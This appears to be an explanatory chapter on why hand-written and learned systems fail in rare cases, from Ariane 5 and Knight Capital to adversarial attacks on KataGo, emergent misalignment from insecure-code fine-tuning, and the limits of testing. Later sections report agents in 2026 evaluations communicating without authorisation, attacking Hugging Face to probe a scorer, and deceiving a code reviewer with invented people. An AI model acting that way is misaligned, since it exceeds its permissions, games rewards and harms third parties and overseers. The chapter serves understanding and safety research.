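The investigation also shows that failures in hand-written software cannot always be explained afterwards. Leveson and Turner conclude that there is no way to determine which software errors, if any, caused three of the six accidents. Readable code had not made AECL's predictions reliable either. Its 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of one in a hundred billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure, and excluded programming errors.

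### Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the accident to an error in the rocket's guidance software, which its makers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit.

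The guidance unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. Its backup ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the error was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running afterwards because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4.

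In machine-learning terms, Ariane 5's speed was an out-of-distribution input. The software had a good record on Ariane 4, but that record included no flights like this one. Traceability would not have helped much either, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, which the supplier followed. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents have come from omissions and other errors in the requirements rather than mistakes in the code.

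The inquiry still explained the failure in just over a month. Its members examined the code, read the memory of the guidance units recovered from the wreckage, and reproduced the error in a simulation. They considered the chain of causes to be established beyond reasonable doubt.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, after a technician left one of eight servers out of a software update. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how this happened. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003, but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part of Power Peg that detected when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 they gave a new function the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

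Seven servers responded correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it should have stopped. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made things worse, because the old code on those servers then responded to the signal too.

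Under DO-178C, the programmers would have had to remove Power Peg or show that nothing could start it by accident. The SEC found that a second person checking the update could have noticed that it had missed a server. People could take these ordinary precautions because they could identify the old function, the signal and the server. However, Knight's attempted repair shows that being able to change one part of a program is of little use to someone who has misunderstood how it interacts with the rest.

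### Why a tiny mistake can have a huge effect

The Therac-25 carried out its check when the variable was 255 and skipped it after the next increment. Ariane 5's software could convert 32,767 but not 32,768. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that such abrupt changes in behaviour are a basic reason software is less reliable than other engineering products.

Parnas points out that traditional engineering deals mainly with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. Engineers who keep the parts within their normal operating range can use mathematics to rule out surprises between the points they have tested. Software instead moves between separate states. A simple device might have few enough states for engineers to test them all, and computer hardware contains many copies of the same small circuits, which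 they can test individually. Software usually has too many states to test and lacks this repeated structure.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the stronger claim in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that computing has no meaningful measure by which small changes always have small effects. He defended this claim in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, where he took the smallest possible change to be switching one bit, a single 0 or 1 in the computer's memory.

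Some bits must matter a great deal. Sixteen bits can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and switching at most 16 bits, one at a time, turns the pattern for 0 into the pattern for 65,535. At least one of those switches must therefore change the number by at least 4,096, which is 65,535 ÷ 16 rounded up. This is true however the programmer assigns numbers to patterns. In the usual arrangement, switching one of the bits changes the number by 32,768.

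Neural networks might seem safer than ordinary programs by Parnas's standard, because they are built from multiplication, addition and the usual fixed functions, which are all continuous. The networks also tend to tolerate small errors. For example, developers often round a model's weights to save memory, with little effect on its average performance.

The continuity of a neural network offers limited reassurance, because a continuous function can still be so steep that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. If a network has to choose between answers, its output also jumps when one score overtakes another. The smallest change a user can make to a language model's prompt is a whole token, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Parnas's engineers could rely on continuity because they knew the operating range of their parts, but developers of a large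 network usually have no such range to work with.

Tolerance of small errors also makes a network harder to diagnose. If one wrong bit ruins a program, someone may find it, but if changing any one weight hardly affects a network's behaviour, the cause of a bad answer is probably spread over many weights.

### Programs that nobody understands

Complaints about incomprehensible software are much older than modern machine learning. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to the subject, according to an essay in the online magazine Eurozine. He wrote that teams of programmers build large systems over many years, and that by the time the systems come into use, most of the programmers have moved on and no individual or small team understands the whole system.

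Weizenbaum thought that organisations therefore make decisions by rules that nobody knows any longer, and that these rules become almost impossible to change because any substantial alteration might break the system permanently. He later cited Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, which he doubted anyone could properly understand. According to Eurozine, the average iPhone app was about five times as long in 2013, and Google has roughly two billion lines of code.

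Parnas argues that dividing a program into modules only partly solves the problem. Programmers can analyse each small module completely, but the modules can still surprise them because the human mind cannot grasp all the conditions that the modules can create together. He adds that repairs often introduce new faults because programmers have to remember so much about what each part means. Two of the changes that led to Knight's losses, moving Power Peg's counter and reusing its signal, are examples of this.

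Even when hand-written code is short enough to understand, people cannot always foresee its results. The Eurozine essay describes a hypothetical chess program that uses no machine learning and examines every possible sequence of moves. Its source code could be short and clear, but checking its results by hand would mean working through about 10^120 games.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* examines how far such problems weaken the case for readable methods. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He begins with what he calls a common view, that testing a system from the outside provides some confidence, and that a system people can inspect allows further checks, including mathematical proof in some cases. On this view, the most useful AI methods tend to be among the least transparent, while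 methods that use hand-written logical rules are easier to inspect but less widely useful.

Muehlhauser then asks whether this ranking holds for large systems. A system with 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes. (A Bayesian network, which is different from a neural network, is a diagram of quantities, called nodes, and the probabilities that connect them.) He is less sure that 100,000 rules would be more transparent than 100,000 nodes. People can at least use the Bayesian network to find out how probable a statement is, whereas the rules may offer no equivalent.

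He also suggests that transparency may depend partly on the tools available for inspecting a system. This is plausible for ordinary software, because programmers who can search two billion lines of code can inspect it much more easily than programmers who have it on paper, even if none of them will ever read it all.

The essay leaves these questions open, and its comparison is not quite the one that matters for large language models. The nodes of a Bayesian network often stand for recognisable things such as a disease or a symptom. Muehlhauser notes that a Bayesian network whose nodes do not match human ideas may be no clearer than a large neural network. The case for hand-written rules at large scale likewise depends on whether their names and comments still describe the rules accurately.

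### Code that models write

The line between hand-written and learned systems has become less clear, because language models now write much of the code at some companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported and cover only new code, not all the code in use.

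As with any other source code, engineers can trace the lines of model-written code to requirements, measure its test coverage and repair it without knowing how the model came up with it. The model's comments may misdescribe the code, but a reader can compare the two, which nobody can do with a chatbot's account of its own computation.

The weakness is that perhaps nobody has read the code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read a million lines. The problem is especially serious when a model writes a lot of code at once, as it can when it ports a program (rewrites it for another language or type of computer). The 2026 port of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, is a prominent case.

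When engineers port a program, they can run the old and new versions on the same tests and compare the results. But versions that agree on those tests may still behave differently on other inputs, as may two learned models with the same benchmark scores. The engineers could find out more by reading the code, if they have time. Hand-written code also goes unread, but its author must at least have considered each line while writing it, and colleagues can sometimes ask the author what it was for.

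### Which differences are fundamental?

The answer to Muehlhauser's question about 100,000 rules depends on what people want to know. They could still say what any one rule does, and could often find out why someone added it, but they might not be able to work out whether the rules could ever combine to produce a dangerous result. With a large neural network, they usually cannot even say what a single weight does, because it has no meaning that they can look up. This is a difference in kind, though perhaps not permanent, since researchers did eventually work out what the parts of the modular-addition network were doing.

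Developers can also check a single line of code against the program's requirements. The line that used the average temperature would have been a mistake even if no bedroom had ever overheated, because the requirement covered "any room". There is no requirement for what a particular weight should be, so developers can judge only what the weights do together. They therefore have much less chance of finding a fault before it has any visible effect.

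Other differences are matters of degree. A repair can have unexpected effects in both hand-written software and trained models, but programmers can usually narrow down where to look in hand-written code. Nobody can fully understand a very large system of either kind, and both can fail badly in conditions their makers did not foresee.

The main advantage of source code in dealing with tail behaviour is that engineers can search it for places where something could go wrong. Lions reports that the Ariane engineers analysed every operation that could cause an error of the kind that destroyed the rocket, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values could not become too large. They were wrong about one of them, and the inquiry found no justification for the decision in the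 source code. But the variable that caused the accident was on their list, and developers of a large neural network cannot yet draw up such a list.

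## How do learned systems come to act far outside the expected range?

Learned systems have gone wrong in several known ways. A model may extrapolate badly beyond its training data, or training may leave its behaviour on new kinds of input to chance. An attacker may search for inputs on which it fails. Further training on a narrow task may change its behaviour on many others, and a system that works for hours without supervision may pursue its task in ways that nobody authorised.

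Developers may foresee a kind of behaviour but not its timing, form or scale, just as people who live beside a river may be sure it will flood one day without knowing when, where or how badly. Developers can still prepare by testing for it or limiting the damage it could do. They are much worse off if they have never thought of that kind of behaviour.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

Suppose a controller sets the heating power of a small building according to the outdoor temperature. Its maker has three measurements from a mild winter: the building needed 8 kW at 0°C, 5 kW at 10°C and nothing at 20°C. The maker expects the power to rise as the weather gets colder and to stay between 0 and 10 kW, the most the wiring can safely carry.

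The quadratic 8 − 0.2T − 0.01T², where T is the outdoor temperature, fits the measurements exactly. The straight line 8.33 − 0.4T, which has the smallest total squared error of any line, is off by at most 0.67 kW.

| Outdoor temperature | Measured power | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0.3 kW |
| 10°C | 5 kW | 5 kW | 4.3 kW |
| 0°C | 8 kW | 8 kW | 8.3 kW |
| −10°C | None | 9 kW | 12.3 kW |
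| −20°C | None | 8 kW | 16.3 kW |
| −40°C | None | 0 kW | 24.3 kW |

At −40°C, the quadratic turns the heating off when people need it most, while the line sets the power to more than twice what the wiring can carry. The quadratic is more misleading because it fits the data perfectly and its output still looks sensible at −10°C. A hand-written cap at 10 kW would prevent the overload but would still let the heating turn off.

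The maker could have foreseen both errors by working out a few more rows of the table. A heating engineer would also know that a building loses heat faster as the weather gets colder, so it cannot need less heating. After either error, anyone can explain it by reading the formula.

It is hard to predict how a neural network will behave far from its training data. Many networks use only weighted sums and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is made up of a finite number of straight pieces, so if an input moves far enough in any one direction, the output ends up following a straight line. The slope of that line depends on weights that were fitted to data elsewhere, so developers may know that the line is coming without knowing whether it will go up or down. If the input is a photograph with thousands of pixels, they cannot graph the output, and they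 may not notice that the photograph lies outside the range of the training data.

Knowing the right equations is not always enough to make a good forecast either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic and tried to forecast it using the same equations that had generated it. The two unknowns were the transmission rate, β, and the number of days a person stays infectious, D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D. A forecaster can therefore estimate this difference from early case numbers, but not β or D separately.

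For example, suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. Either β = 0.6 and D = 2 or β = 0.15 and D = 20 would produce this rate. In a city of a million people, the equations predict a peak of about 15,000 infectious people in the first case and about 300,000 in the second. A planner who looked only at how well the forecast fitted the early cases could prepare far too few hospital beds. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients and data on how often people meet.

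### Training that leaves behaviour undecided

A neural network may have billions of unknown numbers, compared with two in the epidemic forecast, so it has far more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on examples from elsewhere.

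To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies seemed interchangeable, as a developer would expect. They identified 75.9% correctly on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points.

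On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times that on the ordinary photographs. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Although the copies scored nearly equally on ordinary photographs, two copies typically disagreed on 16% of those images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

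A larger network trained on far more images did better, identifying 86.2% of the ordinary photographs, but its copies still varied. They varied less than the copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images and more on low-contrast images, where their standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

The researchers found similar differences in models intended for real use. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar types of camera, but on the new type one copy's probabilities were less trustworthy than the other's. A clinic with the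 new camera could not have told from the standard test which of the two to choose.

In another experiment, the researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, and tested whether each could identify whom a pronoun referred to. Each was right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time. They then used sentences about people's jobs to measure how much each version relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a version's assumptions about gender and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

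None of these models did anything extreme. In the pixelation test, the copies' scores fell by an average of 56 points, much more than they differed from one another. Researchers already knew that image networks do badly on corrupted pictures, so they could have foreseen the kind of failure and roughly how bad it would be. But they could not have predicted from the ordinary test how any particular copy would do. Afterwards, they knew that the seed had caused the differences, because nothing else had changed, but not how one set of starting weights had led to better results on pixelated images than another.

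D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data rewards the wrong rule. One skin cancer network, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. Any copy trained on those pictures would probably learn to use the ink, so testing one copy would reveal the fault in the rest. When a training procedure is underspecified, a good result for one copy is weaker evidence about the next, so developers who retrain a model with the same data and code may need to repeat their unusual tests as well as the standard ones.

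*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller and colleagues, later gave some reassurance. It compared a wide range of image models and found that those with higher scores on the standard test usually did better on new datasets too, although the relationship was weaker for some corrupted images and for tissue scans. This is compatible with D'Amour's results, because Miller's models differed greatly in ability, while D'Amour's copies had almost the same scores. A model with a much higher standard test score will usually do better on unfamiliar inputs, but the score is a poor guide to choosing between models that score about the same.

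### Inputs that someone searches for

Models can have weaknesses that almost never appear in ordinary use but that an opponent can find by searching. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Professionals and enthusiasts, who had practised with it since 2019, would have expected it to lose occasionally to another very strong program, but not to someone who played badly.

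Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned from the results. It could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

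They next trained an adversary against the version with the rule, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The adversary was not a good Go player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

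One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from records of its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Several other Go programs have the same weakness, and other people have since used the method against them.

Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to have some weaknesses, since nobody can work out perfect play in such a complex game. Researchers had also known for years that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture could fool an image network. But Wang and colleagues had reason to think KataGo's weaknesses would be hard to find, because it would probably have come across the easy ones while playing itself. They had foreseen the kind of failure, but not that a person could learn to exploit it.

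The developer responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, including this one. The table gives both studies' results for the ring attack. Visits measure search, which is how much KataGo looks ahead before it moves. Tseng and colleagues consider 64 visits enough for superhuman play.

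| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | Original | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | Original | 72% |
| May 2023, with defence | 4,096 | Trained further | 47% |
| December 2023, with defence | 4,096 | Trained further | 65% |
| May 2024, with defence | 65,536 | Trained further | 56% |

The 72% comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because a powerful home computer takes more than an hour per move to run 10 million visits.

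For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 visits. The new adversary also used a ring, but of a different shape. People find the rings about equally easy to deal with, but what KataGo had learned about some of them did not carry over to the others.

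The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. It also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network probably did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. An opponent with the same weakness would rarely exploit it, so training would do little to correct it.

Wang and colleagues have shown where the network treats rings differently, but not why it misjudges them. They compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. They found a clear difference in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same parts in a similar way.

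The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make an attack require too much computation to be practical. In 2024, however, Tseng and colleagues could still beat every version they had defended.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the next case, ordinary questions were enough to trigger the unexpected behaviour, without a search for special inputs. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. If the examples contain bad computer code, they would expect the model to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a much broader effect. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

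Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code. Each answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The version of the study published in *Nature* reports rates of up to 50% across several models.

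The researchers ran several comparisons to find out what had caused the change:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not give these answers, so training on code was not enough to cause them.
- Other models trained on the same flawed code, but with requests that explained it was for a class on computer security. They did not give these answers either, so the flaws alone could not be responsible.
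- The researchers also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. These complied much more often than the insecure-code models, which still refused many such requests but gave more hostile answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code training had therefore done something other than remove the model's safeguards.
- In a further experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent.

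The second comparison is especially informative because the model learned to write the same code in both cases. The cases differed in whether the code looked like help or sabotage.

This is the clearest case of researchers failing to foresee the kind of behaviour that would occur. Before publishing their results, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible findings would be, including the real ones. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

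Within months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) offered a partial explanation. The researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders to separate its mixed activations. They found a direction that became more active after fine-tuning and was also strongly active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers more often, and weakening it made a fine-tuned model give them less often. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

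On this account, the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people. A malicious person might write code with a hidden flaw, so training can make such code more likely by making the model more like a malicious person in general. This also explains why training on flawed code for a security class was harmless. The experiments with the direction support the account, because changing the supposed cause changed the answers. But they identify only one important influence on the answers and do not trace the whole computation the way researchers did for modular addition.

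The effect is also uneven, with some questions producing many more harmful answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations as it reads a question before any narrow fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned its answers to that question will be afterwards. They also tried changing the training schedule to teach a model the narrow task without the broad effect, but none of the strong runs learned the task as well while staying better aligned on the other questions.

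Researchers can therefore now partly predict what form the effect will take, but they could do so only after Betley and colleagues had shown that it existed.

### Agents that work alone for a long time

Many language models now work as agents that run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next, sometimes for days. Each action changes what the model reads before it acts again, so a small departure from the task can lead to a larger one.

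In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym on several models. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately, without internet access, and either succeed or fail. Instead, some found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

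The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company. Their written reasoning shows that some recognised they might be exceeding their task but carried on, while others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them into the program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

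Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the proof, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

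OpenAI treats much of this behaviour as reward hacking, in which a system obtains a reward in a way its designers did not intend. It compares the attack to a well-known case about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt each other's goals. It believes the communication grew out of training in which models were supposed to work together. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the system's limits became more common as the run went on.

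These accounts explain fairly well what the agents were trying to do, but less well why training produced a model that would go so far or why some agents refused when others did not. They also depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reliably show what caused their actions. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

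OpenAI had good reason to expect something like this. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity caused a service to fail. The security team repaired it and restarted the evaluations, but the leaders responsible did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In the week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

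Agents had already cheated and left messages for each other before July, so the surprise was mainly the scale. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone expected hundreds of them to divide up the work and attack another company.

### How much were the tests to blame?

A second incident followed within days, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

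Nine of the ten runs were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among its 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this again, because most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

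The tests themselves may have produced much of this behaviour. Both organisations had turned off safeguards that normally apply to the public versions of the models, to measure everything the models could do. AISI had also given its agents internet access, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and says there is no clear sign of anything similar outside tests. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

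OpenAI's later experiments partly support the sceptic. When OpenAI gave a model the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into the systems around it during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered a great deal. But even a rate 100 times lower could still matter for a model that people use millions of times.

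The faulty instructions don't explain every case either, because AISI found that in some runs the agent acted the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Impossible tasks can also arise outside badly designed tests, such as when an ordinary user asks an agent to recover a file that no longer exists or to fix a program without access to the broken part.

AISI also had a recent warning, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and the behaviour AISI reported took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI says it had allowed internet access so agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse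 the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

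## How much can testing reveal about behaviour too rare to appear in a test?

In 10 of AISI's 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, so a fairly small set of tests was enough to expose the problem. If agents did this in only one run in 100,000, there would be a 99.9% chance that it never happened in 122 runs, but it might still happen every day once enough people were using the agents.

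Developers can look for rare behaviour by running more tests, and engineers worked out more than thirty years ago how much that can reveal. Researchers have since found ways to get more information from each test by measuring how likely a bad answer was, even when the model gave a good one.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and that testers run n independent trials. The chance that any one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate for which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

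(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.001. At that rate, a model handling ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

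A clean test record gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate could be zero or just below that bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a study that found no misgrading, the misbehaviour it tested for, in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade in about one run in 930. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before the first overdose there. By the same rule, 500 treatments without an overdose leave an upper bound of 0.6%.

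The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers ask 3,000 versions of one question, they learn a lot about how the model answers that question and much less about how it behaves on other tasks.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach of testing

Regulators commonly expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to show this by testing alone. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine running continuously, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

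Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used calculations of this kind to argue that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also considered two alternatives. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers repair a program, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs together, so that if one fails, the others can outvote it. This would help enormously if the programs failed independently, but confirming that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing.

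Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failure. Suppose they consider every failure rate equally plausible before testing. If the rate is r per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−rt), and the chance of none in 2t hours is e^(−2rt). Averaged over all possible rates, the second probability is half the first. After t hours without failure, they should therefore give the system only an even chance of running another t hours without one. To be very confident about the next billion hours, they would need to have already seen many billions without failure, or have other good reasons to expect a low rate.

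The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, it would be unclear how many of the earlier miles still counted.

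These calculations do not depend on how a system works inside, so they apply equally to hand-written software and learned models. But developers of a large neural network depend much more heavily on tests than engineers who can analyse hand-written code. The Ariane engineers, for example, could list the seven variables that might overflow without waiting for a failure.

In one respect, language models are easier to test than aircraft, because developers can run many copies at once and a trial may take only seconds. A million trials without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, that bound would allow up to 3,000 failures daily.

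### Safe answers that could have gone the other way

Counting failures discards information. If two queries both get a safe answer, a simple count treats them as equal, even if the chance of an unsafe answer was 1 in 50 for one and 1 in 50 million for the other.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Developers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the query and counting those that show the behaviour. For one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability exactly, even if the sentence never appears in a sample, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, just as 0.44 × 0.77 gave the probability of "all the" in the textbook's example.

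Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any wording designed to get round the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at each step, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

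| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B includes every request that produced at least one harmful answer, even if the other 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were safe, so it does not show that most answers were harmful. A test with one answer per request would miss most of the requests that sometimes produce a harmful answer. It would also make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe.

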